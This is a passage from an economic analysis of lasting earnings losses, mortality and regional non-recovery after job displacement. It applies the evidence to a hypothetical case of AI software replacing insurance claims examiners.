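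Older workers lost more at every level of schooling, and less educated workers lost more at every age. Athey and colleagues found that the best rule for directing help using only two characteristics was to put older workers in routine occupations first. The claims examiner fits that description or soon will. Young, well-educated city workers outside manufacturing had only modest losses. That group includes many of the software developers and analysts who feature in discussions of AI and jobs.

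Jacobson and colleagues (1993) concluded in the published version of their paper that losses depended only slightly on age and sex. Their sample limited how much age could matter because it included only people born between 1930 and 1959 who had already spent at least six years with one employer. Davis and von Wachter studied a wider range of ages and estimated that men who lost their jobs between the ages of 51 and 60 lost 24 percent of their expected earnings over the next ten years.

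In Sweden, the displaced workers who lost the most earnings mostly stopped working or worked much less, and the effect lasted. Workers with mid-sized losses ended up at lower-paying employers. Displaced workers did not move in meaningful numbers to places with more jobs, even when moving might have helped them.

### Why earnings stay low

Most of displaced workers' long-run earnings loss comes from lower pay for the same time worked, so a worker who finds a new job within a year may still not catch up. Researchers disagree about why the pay stays lower.

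Displaced workers lose earnings partly because some employers pay the same person more than others do. Researchers estimate this employer premium from people who change jobs. If workers who move from a certain insurer to a certain clinic usually take a 10 percent cut, and workers who move the other way usually gain 10 percent, the insurer's premium over the clinic is 10 percent. A displaced worker who had worked up to a high-paying employer starts again at a lower-paying one. Among the German men, the lost premium averaged about 6 percent of pay, and they recovered very little of it over fifteen years. Schmieder and colleagues attribute most of the wage loss to it. In the seven-country comparison, the share of the wage loss attributed to lost premiums ranges from about a third in Spain to all of it in Portugal.

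Lachowska, Mas and Woodbury (2018), in *Sources of Displaced Workers' Long-Term Earnings Losses*, studied workers in Washington State who lost their jobs between 2008 and 2010 after at least six years with one employer. Washington is unusual in recording hours as well as pay. In the first year, nearly all of the earnings loss came from working fewer hours. After five years, the workers earned 16 percent less than the comparison group, and about 70 percent of that gap came from lower hourly wages. Lost employer premiums explained only 17 percent of the fall in wages. About 70 percent of the displaced workers had moved to employers with the same or a higher premium, yet they still took substantial pay cuts.

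Lachowska and colleagues attribute more than half of the wage loss to losing a good match between worker and employer. The claims examiner knew her insurer's policies, its odd computer system and the colleagues who could settle a difficult case. That made her worth more there than at another insurer of the same quality, and it may take her years to find or build an equally good match. The remaining quarter comes from factors that neither explanation covers, such as lost seniority or new employers taking a layoff as a bad sign.

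The German results explain part of the disagreement. Men from the lowest-paying fifth of employers had no premium to lose, and their wages recovered. Men from the top fifth lost more than 10 percent of their pay from the premium alone, and their wages recovered little. So the size of the premium effect depends on which employers are cutting jobs.

Skills matter too. In Pennsylvania, manufacturing workers who found new jobs in the same narrow industry lost 20 percent of their earnings, those who switched to another manufacturing industry lost 18 percent, and those who left manufacturing lost 38 percent. Because workers who stayed in their narrow industry lost about as much as those who switched within manufacturing, losing the use of industry-specific knowledge can hardly explain the losses of either group. Time out of work also goes with lower pay. German men who started another job immediately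 took a pay cut of about 5 percent that mostly faded, while those who spent one to three months without work started about 10 percent down and were still 6 percent down after five years. People who find jobs quickly may differ in other ways, so the delay may not explain the whole gap.

These explanations matter to the dispute over what counts as economic damage. When a good match between worker and employer ends, or a skill goes unused, the economy loses output. When a worker loses a wage premium, the former employer's owners or customers may be keeping the money. An estimate of damage that subtracts such gains would count the lost output but exclude at least some of the lost premiums. However, more productive employers pay higher premiums, so the economy may also lose output when workers move to employers that pay lower ones.

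### When technology removes the job

None of these studies selected layoffs by cause, so they mix layoffs caused by automation with those caused by recessions, factory closures and foreign competition. In *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss* (2023), J. Carter Braxton and Bledi Taska tried to isolate the share of the earnings loss that comes from technology. They used online job advertisements to measure how much each occupation's skill requirements had changed, and estimated that these changes account for 45 percent of the fall in earnings after a job loss. Workers who lack the newly required skills move to occupations where their old skills are still useful but pay less.

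This would apply to the examiner if insurers kept hiring a few examiners to supervise the software. Her twelve years of reading claims would count for less at every insurer. With time and luck, a worker can find another employer that pays a wage premium or is a good match, but the demand for reading claims by hand might not come back.

The closest historical parallel is the automation of telephone operators' work. Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T installed mechanical switching in more than half of its telephone network, so callers could dial numbers themselves. Connecting calls had been one of the most common jobs for young American women, and the machines eliminated most of it. Cities switched at different dates, which let James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross compare them in *Answering the Call of Automation* (2024). They also followed individual women from one census to the next.

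Ten years later, women who had been operators when the machines arrived were more likely than comparable women to be in a lower-paying occupation or out of work. Young women who reached working age after the switch were no less likely to have jobs. Secretarial work and jobs in restaurants and other services had grown enough to employ them.

This result supports the view that automation does lasting harm to the people who hold the automated jobs, even when the wider economy adjusts. It also counts against the idea that removing a large occupation must permanently lower employment. How far the second point applies to AI depends on where the new jobs come from. Telephone switches could only connect calls, so they did not threaten secretarial jobs, but software that reads claims can also draft letters and keep records, the kind of work that women who might have become operators found instead.

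### People who have not started work yet

The event-study method can't measure harm to the graduates whom the insurer no longer hires, because they have no earlier earnings to use as a baseline and haven't lost a job. Researchers instead compare people who started work in bad years with people who started in good ones.

Philip Oreopoulos, Till von Wachter and Andrew Heisz found in 2012 that Canadian college graduates who entered the job market during a recession earned less for about ten years. They began at lower-paying employers and worked their way up by changing jobs. Schmieder and colleagues point out that displaced workers also land at lower-paying employers. Huckfeldt (2022) models both groups together in *Understanding the Scarring Effect of Recessions*. In this model, employers hiring for skilled work raise their standards when the economy is weak, which shuts out newly laid-off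 workers and people who have just left school, even if they would have qualified in better times.

The youngest workers in Davis and von Wachter's data also recovered well when other employers were hiring. Men who lost a job between the ages of 21 and 30, after at least three years in it, earned about 8 percent less than expected over the next twenty years if the economy was growing at the time, and 22 percent less if it was in recession.

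Recession graduates seem to have fared differently from the young women who came after the telephone operators because a recession cuts hiring almost everywhere, while the telephone switch closed only one entry route. Which case AI resembles for young people depends on how many kinds of entry-level work it affects at once. If it takes over junior tasks in insurance, law, accounting and software in the same few years, the recession studies are the better guide, although AI would remain in use after a recession would have ended.

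### How far to trust the estimates

Employers choose whom to lay off, which can bias the comparison. If a firm lays off its weakest staff, their pay might have lagged anyway, and the lag would be wrongly attributed to the layoff. Researchers limit this problem by studying mass layoffs, where poor performance matters less, or complete closures, as in the Swedish study, where it should not matter at all. Jacobson and colleagues also allowed each worker's pay to have its own growth rate, so that people whose pay had been rising slowly were expected to continue that way. This made the estimated loss slightly larger.

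Davis and von Wachter describe a stricter test that von Wachter carried out with two other economists. It compares everyone at firms that had mass layoffs, including the workers those firms kept, with everyone at firms that had none. This should remove any bias from how firms choose whom to lay off, and the results barely changed. Some bias could remain if workers with poor prospects tend to join firms that later fail. Allowing for that makes the losses somewhat smaller, but they are still large.

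The choice of comparison group matters more. Jacobson and colleagues compared displaced workers with people who stayed at one employer until the end of the study. Lachowska and colleagues required comparison workers to keep the same main employer for seven more years. Few workers can count on a career that secure. Bertheau and colleagues found that adding such a requirement to their own analysis can double the estimated loss. Davis and von Wachter required only three years, and reported that the loss falls by about a quarter when the comparison group includes people who left their employers for other reasons.

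The less demanding comparison seems right for assessing AI, because without the software the examiner would have kept her job for a while but still faced the usual chances of quitting, falling ill or losing it for some other reason. The Pennsylvania figure of 25 percent therefore looks too high as a general estimate. But Schmieder and colleagues, who did not exclude comparison workers who later left or lost their jobs, still found a gap of 15 percent after ten years.

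Some workers also disappear from the records because they have retired, moved away, become self-employed or stopped looking for work. In Pennsylvania, about a fifth of the long-serving workers who left their employers never had earnings in the state again. Jacobson and colleagues left them out, which may hide some of the worst outcomes. Schmieder and colleagues counted such people's earnings as zero, which overstates the loss for anyone who had started a business. By that method, displaced men were working about thirty fewer days a year than their matched counterparts after ten years. The gap was about ten days when the researchers counted only people who still appeared in the records. This choice did not affect wages, which account for most of the long-run earnings gap among the men who still appeared.

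Many people who lose a job recover. American employers lay off millions of people every quarter, and Davis and von Wachter think that many of those layoffs, perhaps most, cause little hardship. In Pennsylvania, workers who left employers that were not shrinking much returned to their expected earnings within three to five years. But established workers who lose their jobs in mass layoffs tend to have lasting losses. Their median loss is about as large as the average and lasts longer, so a few extreme cases don't explain the average. A count of catastrophic harm therefore can't treat lasting losses among long-serving workers as exceptions.

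### From mass layoffs to AI

Most AI job losses may not look like the mass layoffs in these studies. An insurer with 2,000 employees that replaces 40 claims examiners has cut its workforce by 2 percent, far below the 30 percent that researchers usually require for a mass layoff. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Displaced Workers Summary* (2026) reports that 44 percent of the long-serving workers displaced from 2023 to 2025 lost their jobs because the employer abolished their position or shift, and 33 percent because the plant or company closed or moved. The studies describe job losses from closures better than those from abolished positions.

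The milder results from Pennsylvania's smaller job cuts are an unreliable guide to what displaced workers lose, because that group includes people who quit for something better, and researchers could not distinguish them from people who were dismissed. Selective layoffs might even do more harm than closures, because the next employer may wonder why this person was chosen. Small cuts at many firms can also cause the same problem as one large closure. If every insurer buys the software within two years, thousands of examiners will be applying for the few jobs that suit them, even though no single company had a mass layoff.

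Other evidence suggests that office workers would lose less than the averages. Jacobson and colleagues found that five years after a mass layoff, workers from finance and services were earning about $2,500 a year less than expected, compared with $11,200 for workers from steel and other primary metals. The median displaced worker in the sample had earned about $23,000. Educated city workers in Sweden also had modest losses.

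A reasonable central guess is that established office workers who lose their jobs to AI while other employers are hiring will lose around 10 to 15 percent of their earnings for ten years or more. A loss of 20 percent or more is plausible if the layoffs come all at once, or if AI also takes over the jobs these workers would have moved to. The higher range is a judgment, because no study has yet followed workers displaced by AI long enough to measure it.

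## Estimating deaths caused by job loss

Economists can match death records with the payroll records used to measure lost earnings, to check whether displaced workers die sooner than similar people who kept their jobs. Even a few early deaths matter to the assessment, because death is irreversible in the strict sense.

### Displaced men in Pennsylvania

The best-known estimate uses the Pennsylvania records that Jacobson and colleagues used to measure lost earnings. In *Job Displacement and Mortality*, Sullivan and von Wachter (2009) matched a sample of those records to Social Security data on deaths anywhere in the United States from 1980 to 2006. They followed 21,573 men born between 1930 and 1959 who had kept one main employer from 1974 to 1979. About a third of the men left in mass layoffs, as Jacobson and colleagues defined them, between 1980 and 1986. Sullivan and von Wachter left out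 women because too few had held one job for that long.

| Period | Average age, roughly | Deaths per 1,000 men a year, not displaced | Deaths per 1,000 men a year, displaced | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1987–1993 | 45 to 51 | 3.7 | 5.2 | 40% |
| 1994–1999 | 52 to 57 | 7.1 | 8.1 | 15% |
| 2000–2006 | 58 to 64 | 10.3 | 11.9 | 16% |

Part of this gap could come from differences that existed before the layoffs, since the displaced men had earned about 6 percent less in the 1970s. To allow for that, Sullivan and von Wachter estimated the following equation:

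ln(pᵢₜ / (1 − pᵢₜ)) = δDᵢₜ + βxᵢ + χ(ageᵢₜ) + φₜ

- pᵢₜ is the chance that man i dies in year t, given that he was alive when the year began.
- Dᵢₜ equals 1 once he has lost his job in a mass layoff, and 0 otherwise.
- xᵢ describes his working life before the layoffs, such as the level and steadiness of his pay.
- χ and φₜ absorb the effects of age and of the calendar year.

Death in any one year is rare, so δ is close to the percentage rise in the risk of dying. That rise averaged about 17 percent over the whole period. In the first years after the layoff, the risk was 50 to 100 percent higher than expected. The increase then shrank gradually, and from the sixteenth year onward it stayed at about 13 percent.

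Sullivan and von Wachter calculate that losing a job at 40 shortens a man's life expectancy by 1.0 to 1.5 years if the 10 to 15 percent increase in his risk of death lasts for the rest of his life. An adult's chance of dying rises by roughly 10 percent with each year of age, so a lasting increase of this size is like being a year or so older from then on. Men who lost their jobs in their fifties lost less life expectancy, and those displaced after 60 had almost no long-run increase in risk. These older men were closer to a pension and to Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans.

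Sick people lose their jobs more often than healthy ones, which could make job loss look deadlier than it is. A man who died while his firm was cutting staff would also look displaced in the records, so Sullivan and von Wachter dropped everyone who died in the year of the layoff. They also made the same kind of firm-wide comparison that von Wachter used to check the earnings losses, and found long-run effects of similar size. Poor health before the layoff is therefore unlikely to explain the result. Sullivan and von Wachter think their figures may still be somewhat high for a typical displaced worker, since Pennsylvania was in a severe recession.

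Lost pay seems to account for much of the long-run effect. Among men in the sample, having 10 percent higher earnings was associated with about a 5 percent lower risk of death. Displacement cut long-run earnings by 15 to 20 percent, which would predict a 7.5 to 10 percent rise in risk, or half to three-quarters of the rise Sullivan and von Wachter found. They do not claim that lower pay caused the deaths, since depression after a layoff could both reduce a man's earnings and shorten his life. When they compared groups of workers instead of individuals, the link between lost earnings and death was 40 to 50 percent weaker in most of their samples.

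### Evidence from the Nordic countries

Danish and Swedish workers have public health care and more generous benefits than American workers, so studying them can test whether a welfare state prevents these deaths. Browning and Heinesen (2011), in *Effect of Job Loss Due to Plant Closure on Mortality and Hospitalisation*, studied 33,070 Danish men whose workplaces closed between 1986 and 2002. They estimated each man's chance of working at a plant about to close, based on his health, work history and other characteristics, and gave more weight to comparison men who resembled the displaced men.

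The Danish men's risk of death was 84 percent higher than expected in the year of the closure, 36 percent higher over the first four years, 17 percent higher over the first ten and 10 percent higher over the first twenty. Deaths from circulatory disease rose, as did suicides and deaths connected with alcohol, traffic accidents and mental illness, but deaths from cancer did not. That pattern makes sense if stress is the cause, because cancer usually takes much longer to develop. The effect was larger where local unemployment was high, so it may also be larger when a wave of layoffs hits one occupation everywhere at once.

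*Does Job Loss Shorten Life?* (Eliason and Storrie, 2009) examined everyone in Sweden displaced by a workplace closure in 1987 or 1988. Men's risk of death was 44 percent higher for four years, with no increase after that. Women's overall risk did not rise, but suicides and alcohol-related deaths roughly doubled in the short run for both sexes. *Alcohol-related morbidity and mortality following involuntary job loss* (Eliason, 2015) found more alcohol-related deaths among both men and women in the twelve years after Swedish closures in the 1990s.

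Other Nordic results are weaker. Sullivan and von Wachter report that Mari Rege, Kjetil Telle and Mark Votruba found a somewhat higher risk of death after Norwegian plants cut staff, while Pekka Martikainen, Netta Mäki and Markus Jäntti found no effect in Finland. More recent studies from the Netherlands and Brazil found that men who lost their jobs in closures or mass layoffs were more likely to die. Overall, the short-run increase in men's risk of death is well established. The long-run increase is less certain and probably smaller where benefits are better, and the evidence for women is limited.

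All of these studies look at sudden job losses. *Mortality, morbidity, and occupational decline* (Hernnäs, 2023) looks at the slow shrinking of occupations, which is closer to what software might do to claims examiners. Hernnäs recorded Swedish workers' occupations in 1985 and counted an occupation as declining if employment in the matching American occupation fell by more than 25 percent over the next three decades. Typists counted as declining, for example, but secretaries did not.

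Hernnäs estimates that among people aged 25 to 36 in 1985, those in declining occupations were 5 to 11 percent more likely to die by 2015 than similar workers in other occupations. The increase was almost 20 percent for the lowest-paid third within each occupation. Men had more deaths from heart and circulatory disease, and women had 31 to 37 percent more deaths from suicide, drugs or alcohol. Average earnings losses were only 2 to 5 percent over 28 years, so lost pay probably doesn't explain the whole increase in deaths. The estimates cover everyone in the declining occupations, including people who never lost a job. Hernnäs notes that they may be too high, because workers in other occupations may have gained when these occupations declined.

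### Places that lost factories

Job losses can also harm people who did not lose a job, including children, retired parents and neighbors. To include these people, economists compare death rates between places. Justin Pierce and Peter Schott (2020) studied American counties after 2000, when the United States made its low tariffs on Chinese goods permanent. Fatal drug overdoses rose among working-age people in counties whose industries faced more Chinese competition.

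Atheendar Venkataramani and colleagues (2020) compared manufacturing counties near car assembly plants that closed with counties whose plants stayed open. Five years after a closure, opioid overdoses were killing about 8.6 more working-age adults per 100,000 each year in the affected counties. Rourke O'Brien, Elizabeth Bair and Venkataramani (2022) studied the spread of industrial robots between 1993 and 2007 and found that death rates for men and women aged 45 to 54 rose more where industry adopted more robots. This is the nearest precedent for deaths caused by machines that replace workers, though the workers were in factories rather than offices.

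Finkelstein, Notowidigdo and Shi (2026), in *Trading Goods for Lives*, applied the same approach to NAFTA, the 1994 trade agreement between the United States, Canada and Mexico. They measured how much each local labor market depended on industries that tariffs had protected and in which Mexico was a strong exporter. In an area with average exposure, the annual death rate over the fifteen years after the agreement was 0.68 percent higher than it would otherwise have been. Men who were 25 to 44 in 1994 had the largest proportional increase. In the most exposed quarter of areas, their death rate rose by 8.9 percent relative to the least exposed quarter.

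About half of the extra deaths were among people aged 65 and over, few of whom could have lost a job. Three-quarters of those older people were women, mostly widows. Finkelstein and her co-authors suggest that some had relied on money from children or grandchildren who were now out of work. If so, a study that follows only displaced workers misses some of the deaths.

### Why deaths fell in the Great Recession

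The strongest evidence against this picture comes from a much larger wave of job losses. Finkelstein, Notowidigdo and colleagues (2025), in *Lives versus Livelihoods*, compared 741 local labor markets by how much unemployment rose between 2007 and 2009. The age-adjusted death rate fell by 0.5 percent for each additional percentage point of unemployment. Unemployment rose by 4.6 points on average, which implies a 2.3 percent lower death rate. The lower rate lasted at least ten years, although the estimates for the later years are much less precise. The same economists surveyed more than 300 experts in 2023, and half predicted that the recession had raised the death rate, while only 27 percent predicted a fall.

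Deaths might have fallen in the areas the recession hit hardest because people had moved away. To test this, the economists tracked older people on Medicare according to where they had lived in 2003, and deaths still fell. Cancer deaths did not change, although they would have fallen too if the population had simply shrunk. Both findings suggest that the fall in deaths was real and not a result of migration.

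About three-quarters of the deaths avoided were among people aged 65 and over, whose incomes were hardly affected by local job losses. The cause must therefore have also affected people without jobs, and the most likely one is cleaner air. Factories, power stations and traffic produced less fine-particle pollution in the areas with the largest job losses. Depending on the method, cleaner air accounts for between about a fifth and all of the fall in deaths. The economists found no significant change in smoking, exercise or drinking, and no improvement in nursing home staffing.

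Deaths can rise among displaced workers while falling in the area as a whole, because displaced workers are a small group. Suppose an area has a million people, 8,000 of whom die in a normal year. A recession displaces 10,000 long-serving workers, of whom 40 would normally die in a year. If their risk rises by 50 to 100 percent, 20 to 40 more of them die. If total deaths fall by 2.3 percent, or 184, deaths among everyone else must have fallen by 204 to 224. Sullivan and von Wachter gave much the same explanation in 2009, adding that recessions give many people more free time, while displaced workers mostly return to work at lower pay.

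This doesn't explain why trade competition raised total deaths while the recession lowered them. The NAFTA paper suggests that the difference depends on which sectors lost jobs. Finkelstein and colleagues calculated that over 80 percent of the fall in employment due to NAFTA was in manufacturing, compared with 15 percent in the Great Recession. They then separated the recession's job losses by sector. When the share of adults working in manufacturing fell by one percentage point, the local death rate rose by 1.4 percent. When the share working in other sectors fell by the same amount, the death rate fell by 1.1 percent. Nobody knows why the sectors differ, but factory workers may have had more to lose because their jobs were unusually good.

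Although claims examiners work outside manufacturing, the evidence does not show that replacing them with software would save lives. In Pennsylvania, the long-run rise in risk for displaced men outside manufacturing did not differ significantly from the rise for factory workers, so a fall in an area's total deaths does not show that displaced office workers are safe. The benefit in the recession also probably came from less economic activity, whereas an insurer that automates its claims department handles as many claims as before, using software that needs electricity. Fewer commuters would reduce air pollution a little, but there is no reason to expect a general fall in pollution.

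The recession study also cannot detect effects that were the same everywhere, such as a national increase in anxiety, because it compares areas with one another. That limitation matters more for AI, which employers across the country may adopt at about the same time.

### Counting the extra deaths

Everyone dies eventually, so an "extra" death is one that happens earlier than it otherwise would have, and any count has to cover a fixed period. The simplest calculation starts with 100,000 displaced workers and a normal death rate of 0.4 percent a year, or 400 deaths. A rise of 10 to 15 percent adds 40 to 60 deaths a year. For a million displaced workers, the same rise adds 400 to 600 a year, or 8,000 to 12,000 over twenty years.

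This does not account for death rates rising with age or the effect of job loss fading. The Pennsylvania data can supply better inputs. The men who were not displaced died at annual rates of 3.7 per 1,000 for the first seven years, 7.1 for the next six, and 10.3 for the last seven. At those rates, about 131,000 of a million men aged about 45 would die within twenty years without layoffs. The table shows how many more would die if all of them lost their jobs, under different assumptions about how much job loss raises the risk.

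| Assumed rise in the risk of death | Extra deaths after 4 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% throughout | 1,400 | 4,500 | 12,100 |
| 15% throughout | 2,200 | 6,700 | 18,100 |
| As for Danish men: 36% over 4 years, 17% over 10, 10% over 20 | 5,200 | 7,600 | 12,100 |
| As for Swedish men: 44% for 4 years, then none | 6,400 | 6,200 | 5,600 |

How quickly the added risk of death fades affects both the total number of extra deaths and when they happen. If the risk follows the Danish pattern, more than 40 percent of the extra deaths over twenty years happen in the first four, compared with about 12 percent if the risk is 10 percent higher throughout. The Danish averages imply that the added risk fell to about 8 percent in years five to ten and 6 percent after that. If the risk follows the Swedish pattern, the total shrinks over time because some of the men who died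 early would have died by then anyway.

Applying the death rates of Pennsylvania's displaced men directly gives about 24,000 extra deaths. But adjusting for earlier earnings lowered Sullivan and von Wachter's estimate by about a quarter, and the same reduction here gives roughly 18,000 deaths, the same as assuming a constant 15 percent increase in death rates.

The same percentage rise in mortality causes fewer extra deaths among younger people, who are less likely to die in any given year. A 10 to 15 percent rise means 370 to 550 extra deaths a year among a million men in their late forties, compared with 1,030 to 1,540 among a million men around 60. Of the Swedes aged 25 to 36 whom Hernnäs studied, 5.8 percent died within thirty years, so an increase of 5 to 11 percent would add 2,900 to 6,400 deaths per million over that period. But a younger person who dies early loses more years of life.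 If each of a million workers displaced at 40 loses 1.0 to 1.5 years of life expectancy, the total is 1.0 to 1.5 million years, much of which a twenty-year count of deaths would miss.

The 700,000 displaced office workers in the test case would probably lose less pay than Pennsylvania's men did. If they lost 10 to 15 percent of their earnings, the Pennsylvania link between pay and death implies a 5 to 7.5 percent rise in their risk of death. For 700,000 men in their mid-forties, that is about 4,300 to 6,400 extra deaths over twenty years. Many of the office workers would be women, who die at lower rates and whose overall risk of death did not rise after job loss in Sweden, so a reasonable central estimate is 3,000 to 6,000 extra deaths.

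The plausible range is wider. The total is about 2,000 if half the workers are women whose risk does not change and the men follow the Swedish pattern, and about 13,000 if everyone's risk rises by 15 percent from the same starting rates. All of these figures reach the "thousands" of deaths in OpenAI's definition of severe harm, if deaths spread over twenty years count. The central estimate comes to 150 to 300 deaths a year, in a group where several thousand people would die each year anyway, and death certificates would not show which deaths the layoffs had caused.

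## Testing whether places and economies recover

The studies of earnings and deaths follow people, so they can't show whether the town or country where those people live recovers. To test that, economists track employment or output in a whole area for years after a shock. It is hard to distinguish an area that recovers slowly from one that never will.

### A simple model of recovery

Suppose a recession leaves the share of adults with jobs in a region 5 percentage points lower than it would have been. If a fixed share of each year's gap remains the next year, the gap follows this equation:

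gₜ = ρgₜ₋₁ + eₜ

- gₜ is the gap in year t.
- ρ (rho) is the share of last year's gap that remains.
- eₜ is any new shock that arrives in year t.

Without new shocks, the gap after n years is ρⁿ times the original gap. Its half-life, the time it takes to shrink by half, is ln 0.5 ÷ ln ρ.

| Share of the gap that remains each year (ρ) | Half-life | Gap after 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
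|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 year | 0.2 points | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 0.9 | 6.6 years | 3.0 points | 1.7 | 0.6 |
| 0.95 | 13.5 years | 3.9 points | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| 1.0 | Never halves | 5.0 points | 5.0 | 5.0 |

Blanchard and Summers (1986), in *Hysteresis and the European Unemployment Problem*, formally define hysteresis as ρ equal to 1, so that a shock never fades, but they also use the word loosely for any value close to 1. A finding of hysteresis can therefore mean that a gap never closes or that it takes more than a decade to halve.

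Values of 0.95 and 1 lead to very different long-run outcomes but are almost indistinguishable from one year to the next. If the starting gap is 5 points, the remaining gaps differ by a quarter of a point after one year and by 2 points after ten. Blanchard and Summers estimated the equation from about a century of British and American unemployment rates and found that new shocks were typically about 2 points a year in both countries. Over ten years, shocks of that size typically add up to 5 or 6 points, enough to hide a 2-point difference.

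The estimated ρ was 0.93 for Britain and 0.90 for the United States, each with a standard error of 0.04. For Britain, the rough range is 0.85 to 1.01, so the half-life could be anywhere from about four years to infinite. Estimates of ρ also tend to be too low. If the true value were 1, a century of yearly figures would produce an estimate of about 0.95 on average, so an estimate of 0.95 may come from an economy that never recovers.

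Older data are of limited help because a long series includes wars and policy changes that alter the economy itself. Cerra, Fatás and Saxena point out in their review, *Hysteresis and Business Cycles*, that one episode, the Great Depression and the military spending that ended it, would dominate American data for the twentieth century. Researchers can't show that a loss is permanent within any period that matters to a company releasing an AI model, but they can measure whether more than half of the loss remains after ten years, which requires ρ to be above 0.93 in this statistical model.

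### Unemployment in Europe and output after crises

In the 1960s, unemployment averaged 1.9 percent in Britain, 0.9 percent in France and 0.8 percent in West Germany. By 1985, it had reached 12.0, 10.7 and 8.4 percent. In the United States, it rose to 9.7 percent in 1982 but fell to 7.3 percent by 1985.

Weak demand caused part of Europe's high unemployment in the 1980s, since governments had cut spending and raised interest rates. According to the standard theory, unemployment above an economy's "natural rate" should push inflation down until hiring recovers. But British inflation rose slightly between 1984 and 1985, when 12 percent of workers were unemployed. Other economists had estimated that Britain's natural rate, at which inflation holds steady, rose from 2.4 percent in the late 1960s to 9.2 percent in the early 1980s, so it seemed to have followed actual unemployment upward. Unemployment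 benefits probably did not cause this rise, because they replaced about half of earnings in Britain throughout this period.

Blanchard and Summers suggested that the cause was how employers and workers set pay. Employers bargain with their current workers, whom the theory calls insiders. Suppose an insurer has 100 examiners and dismisses 10 in a recession. When business returns, the remaining 90 can push for a raise so large that the insurer can afford only 90 examiners. The 10 former colleagues have no part in the bargaining, so a temporary recession lowers employment permanently.

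European unemployment did eventually come down, and Cerra and colleagues conclude that the rise was highly persistent but not permanent. Blanchard and Summers had already noted a similar reversal in the United States, where unemployment stayed high for most of the 1930s and then dropped sharply in 1939 and 1940, mostly because demand rose. Blanchard, who originated the hysteresis theory with Summers, judged in *Should We Reject the Natural Rate Hypothesis?* (2018) that the evidence against an independent natural rate was suggestive but not conclusive. *Estimating Hysteresis Effects* (Furlanetto, Lepetit and colleagues, 2025) found that some falls in demand do lower employment permanently, by pushing people into long-term unemployment or out of the labor force, and that the least productive workers bear most of the loss.

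The damage to output lasts longer. In a study of 190 countries that their review covers, Cerra and Saxena found that growth usually resumed after a crisis but output stayed below its earlier path. The loss was about 5 percent after balance-of-payments crises (shortages of foreign currency), 10 percent after banking crises and 15 percent when both happened together. The United States has recovered more fully than most countries. Some of the damage elsewhere may have begun before the 2008 crisis, since productivity growth in several rich economies was already slowing.

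Output is a poor measure of harm from AI, however, because it would probably rise as software replaced the examiners.

### Cities after recessions

Yagan (2019), in *Employment Hysteresis from the Great Recession*, compared American areas by how much unemployment rose between 2007 and 2009, then used administrative records to measure employment in 2015. Each extra point of increase in unemployment lowered the 2015 employment rate by more than 0.3 points. All else equal, a city where unemployment rose by 6 points would have had an employment rate about one point lower in 2015 than a city where it rose by 3. Scaled up to the whole country, the effect accounts for more than half of the age-adjusted fall in employment from 2007 to 2015. Older and lower-paid people lost more, and moving away replaced little of the lost income.

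A single measurement in 2015 can't show whether the gap was still closing. If three-tenths of the shock remained after six years, ρ could be about 0.82, in which case almost nothing would be left by 2030. But the area could equally have recovered quickly at first and then stopped.

*The Evolution of Local Labor Markets after Recessions* (Hershbein and Stuart, 2023) covers five American recessions between 1973 and 2009. When a metropolitan area lost 10 percent of its jobs relative to others during a recession, its employment was still about 11 percent lower seven to nine years after the low point. About half of that gap reflected a smaller population. The rest reflected a fall in the share of people with jobs, which was 3.4 percentage points lower on average. The gaps lasted until at least 2019.

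These results contradict an influential 1992 study by Olivier Blanchard and Lawrence Katz, which found that employment rates in American states recover within about ten years because people move to where the jobs are. Hershbein and Stuart argue that the difference comes from the statistical method. Blanchard and Katz, and several economists after them, estimated a more elaborate version of the persistence model from a few decades of data. When Hershbein and Stuart applied that method to artificial data with a permanent loss built in, the estimates still showed a full recovery. The error remained large even with 100 years of data.

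They also found that after the 2001 and 2007–2009 recessions, population fell in the worst-affected areas because fewer people moved in. Contrary to the usual account, the number moving out also fell. Workers who lost jobs mostly stayed, so migration is less likely to protect them.

All of these estimates compare places with one another, so they do not show that any place failed to recover in absolute terms. Suppose 80 percent of adults have jobs in each of two cities of equal size. A recession cuts the rate to 70 percent in one and 76 percent in the other, and ten years later the rates are 78 and 82 percent. The average is back to 80 percent, but the first city is still 4 points behind the second. Hershbein and Stuart stress that a lasting gap between cities is consistent with a full national recovery.

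### The trade shock from China

Chinese imports are a closer parallel than recessions to software that keeps doing the work, because the imports continued. Competition from China grew rapidly after it joined the World Trade Organization in 2001 and levelled off around 2010. *On the Persistence of the China Shock* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2021) found that the areas most exposed to this competition still had lower employment rates and lower income per person in 2019. It also estimated that average real income fell in absolute terms in many areas, even on generous assumptions about how much people gained from cheaper goods.

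In *Places versus people*, Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2025) then separated what happened to places from what happened to the workers in them. They linked payroll records to census data for 2000 to 2019 and measured how much each area relied on industries in which Chinese imports later grew. To isolate the import growth that came from China rather than from trouble at American firms, they used the rise in Chinese exports to eight other rich countries.

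The table shows the effect of exposure one standard deviation above average. Job figures are percentages of the area's working-age population in 2000.

| Measure | Effect by 2010 | Effect by 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing jobs | −0.8 | −1.4 |
| Other jobs | +0.5 | +3.5 |
| All jobs | −0.3 | +2.1 |
| Share of working-age adults with a job (percentage points) | −1.4 | −1.0 |

By 2019, exposed areas had more than replaced the lost jobs, but their working-age population had grown by 3 to 5 percent relative to other areas, so a smaller share of their adults were working. The fall in the employment rate is less certain in 2019 than in 2010, because the standard error is 0.6 points and the true effect could be zero.

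The new jobs were mainly in health care, education, shops and restaurants, and they went mostly to people who had been children in 2000 and to immigrants starting their first American jobs. The extra flow of former factory workers into local service jobs was only about a tenth as large as the growth in those jobs. Autor and colleagues suggest that retired factory workers helped create the demand for local services, because their pensions and Medicare brought federal money into the area and paid for nurses and clinics.

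People who had worked in manufacturing in 2000 did worse than the areas around them, though not on every measure. Their employment rate was about one point lower in 2010 for the same level of exposure, and most of that gap had closed by 2019. But the 2019 comparison leaves out anyone older than 45 in 2000, because they had passed 64 by then, and this may hide some of the lasting damage. Those still in the data were also less likely to work in industries that pay a premium, and those who had started in the lowest-paid third were less likely to move up into well-paid work. The evidence that former factory workers ended up in worse jobs is therefore stronger than the evidence that they ended up out of work.

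Exposed workers became less likely to take a job in another area. Much of the decline in manufacturing employment came from young men without degrees who never entered the industry, as with the graduates the insurer no longer hires.

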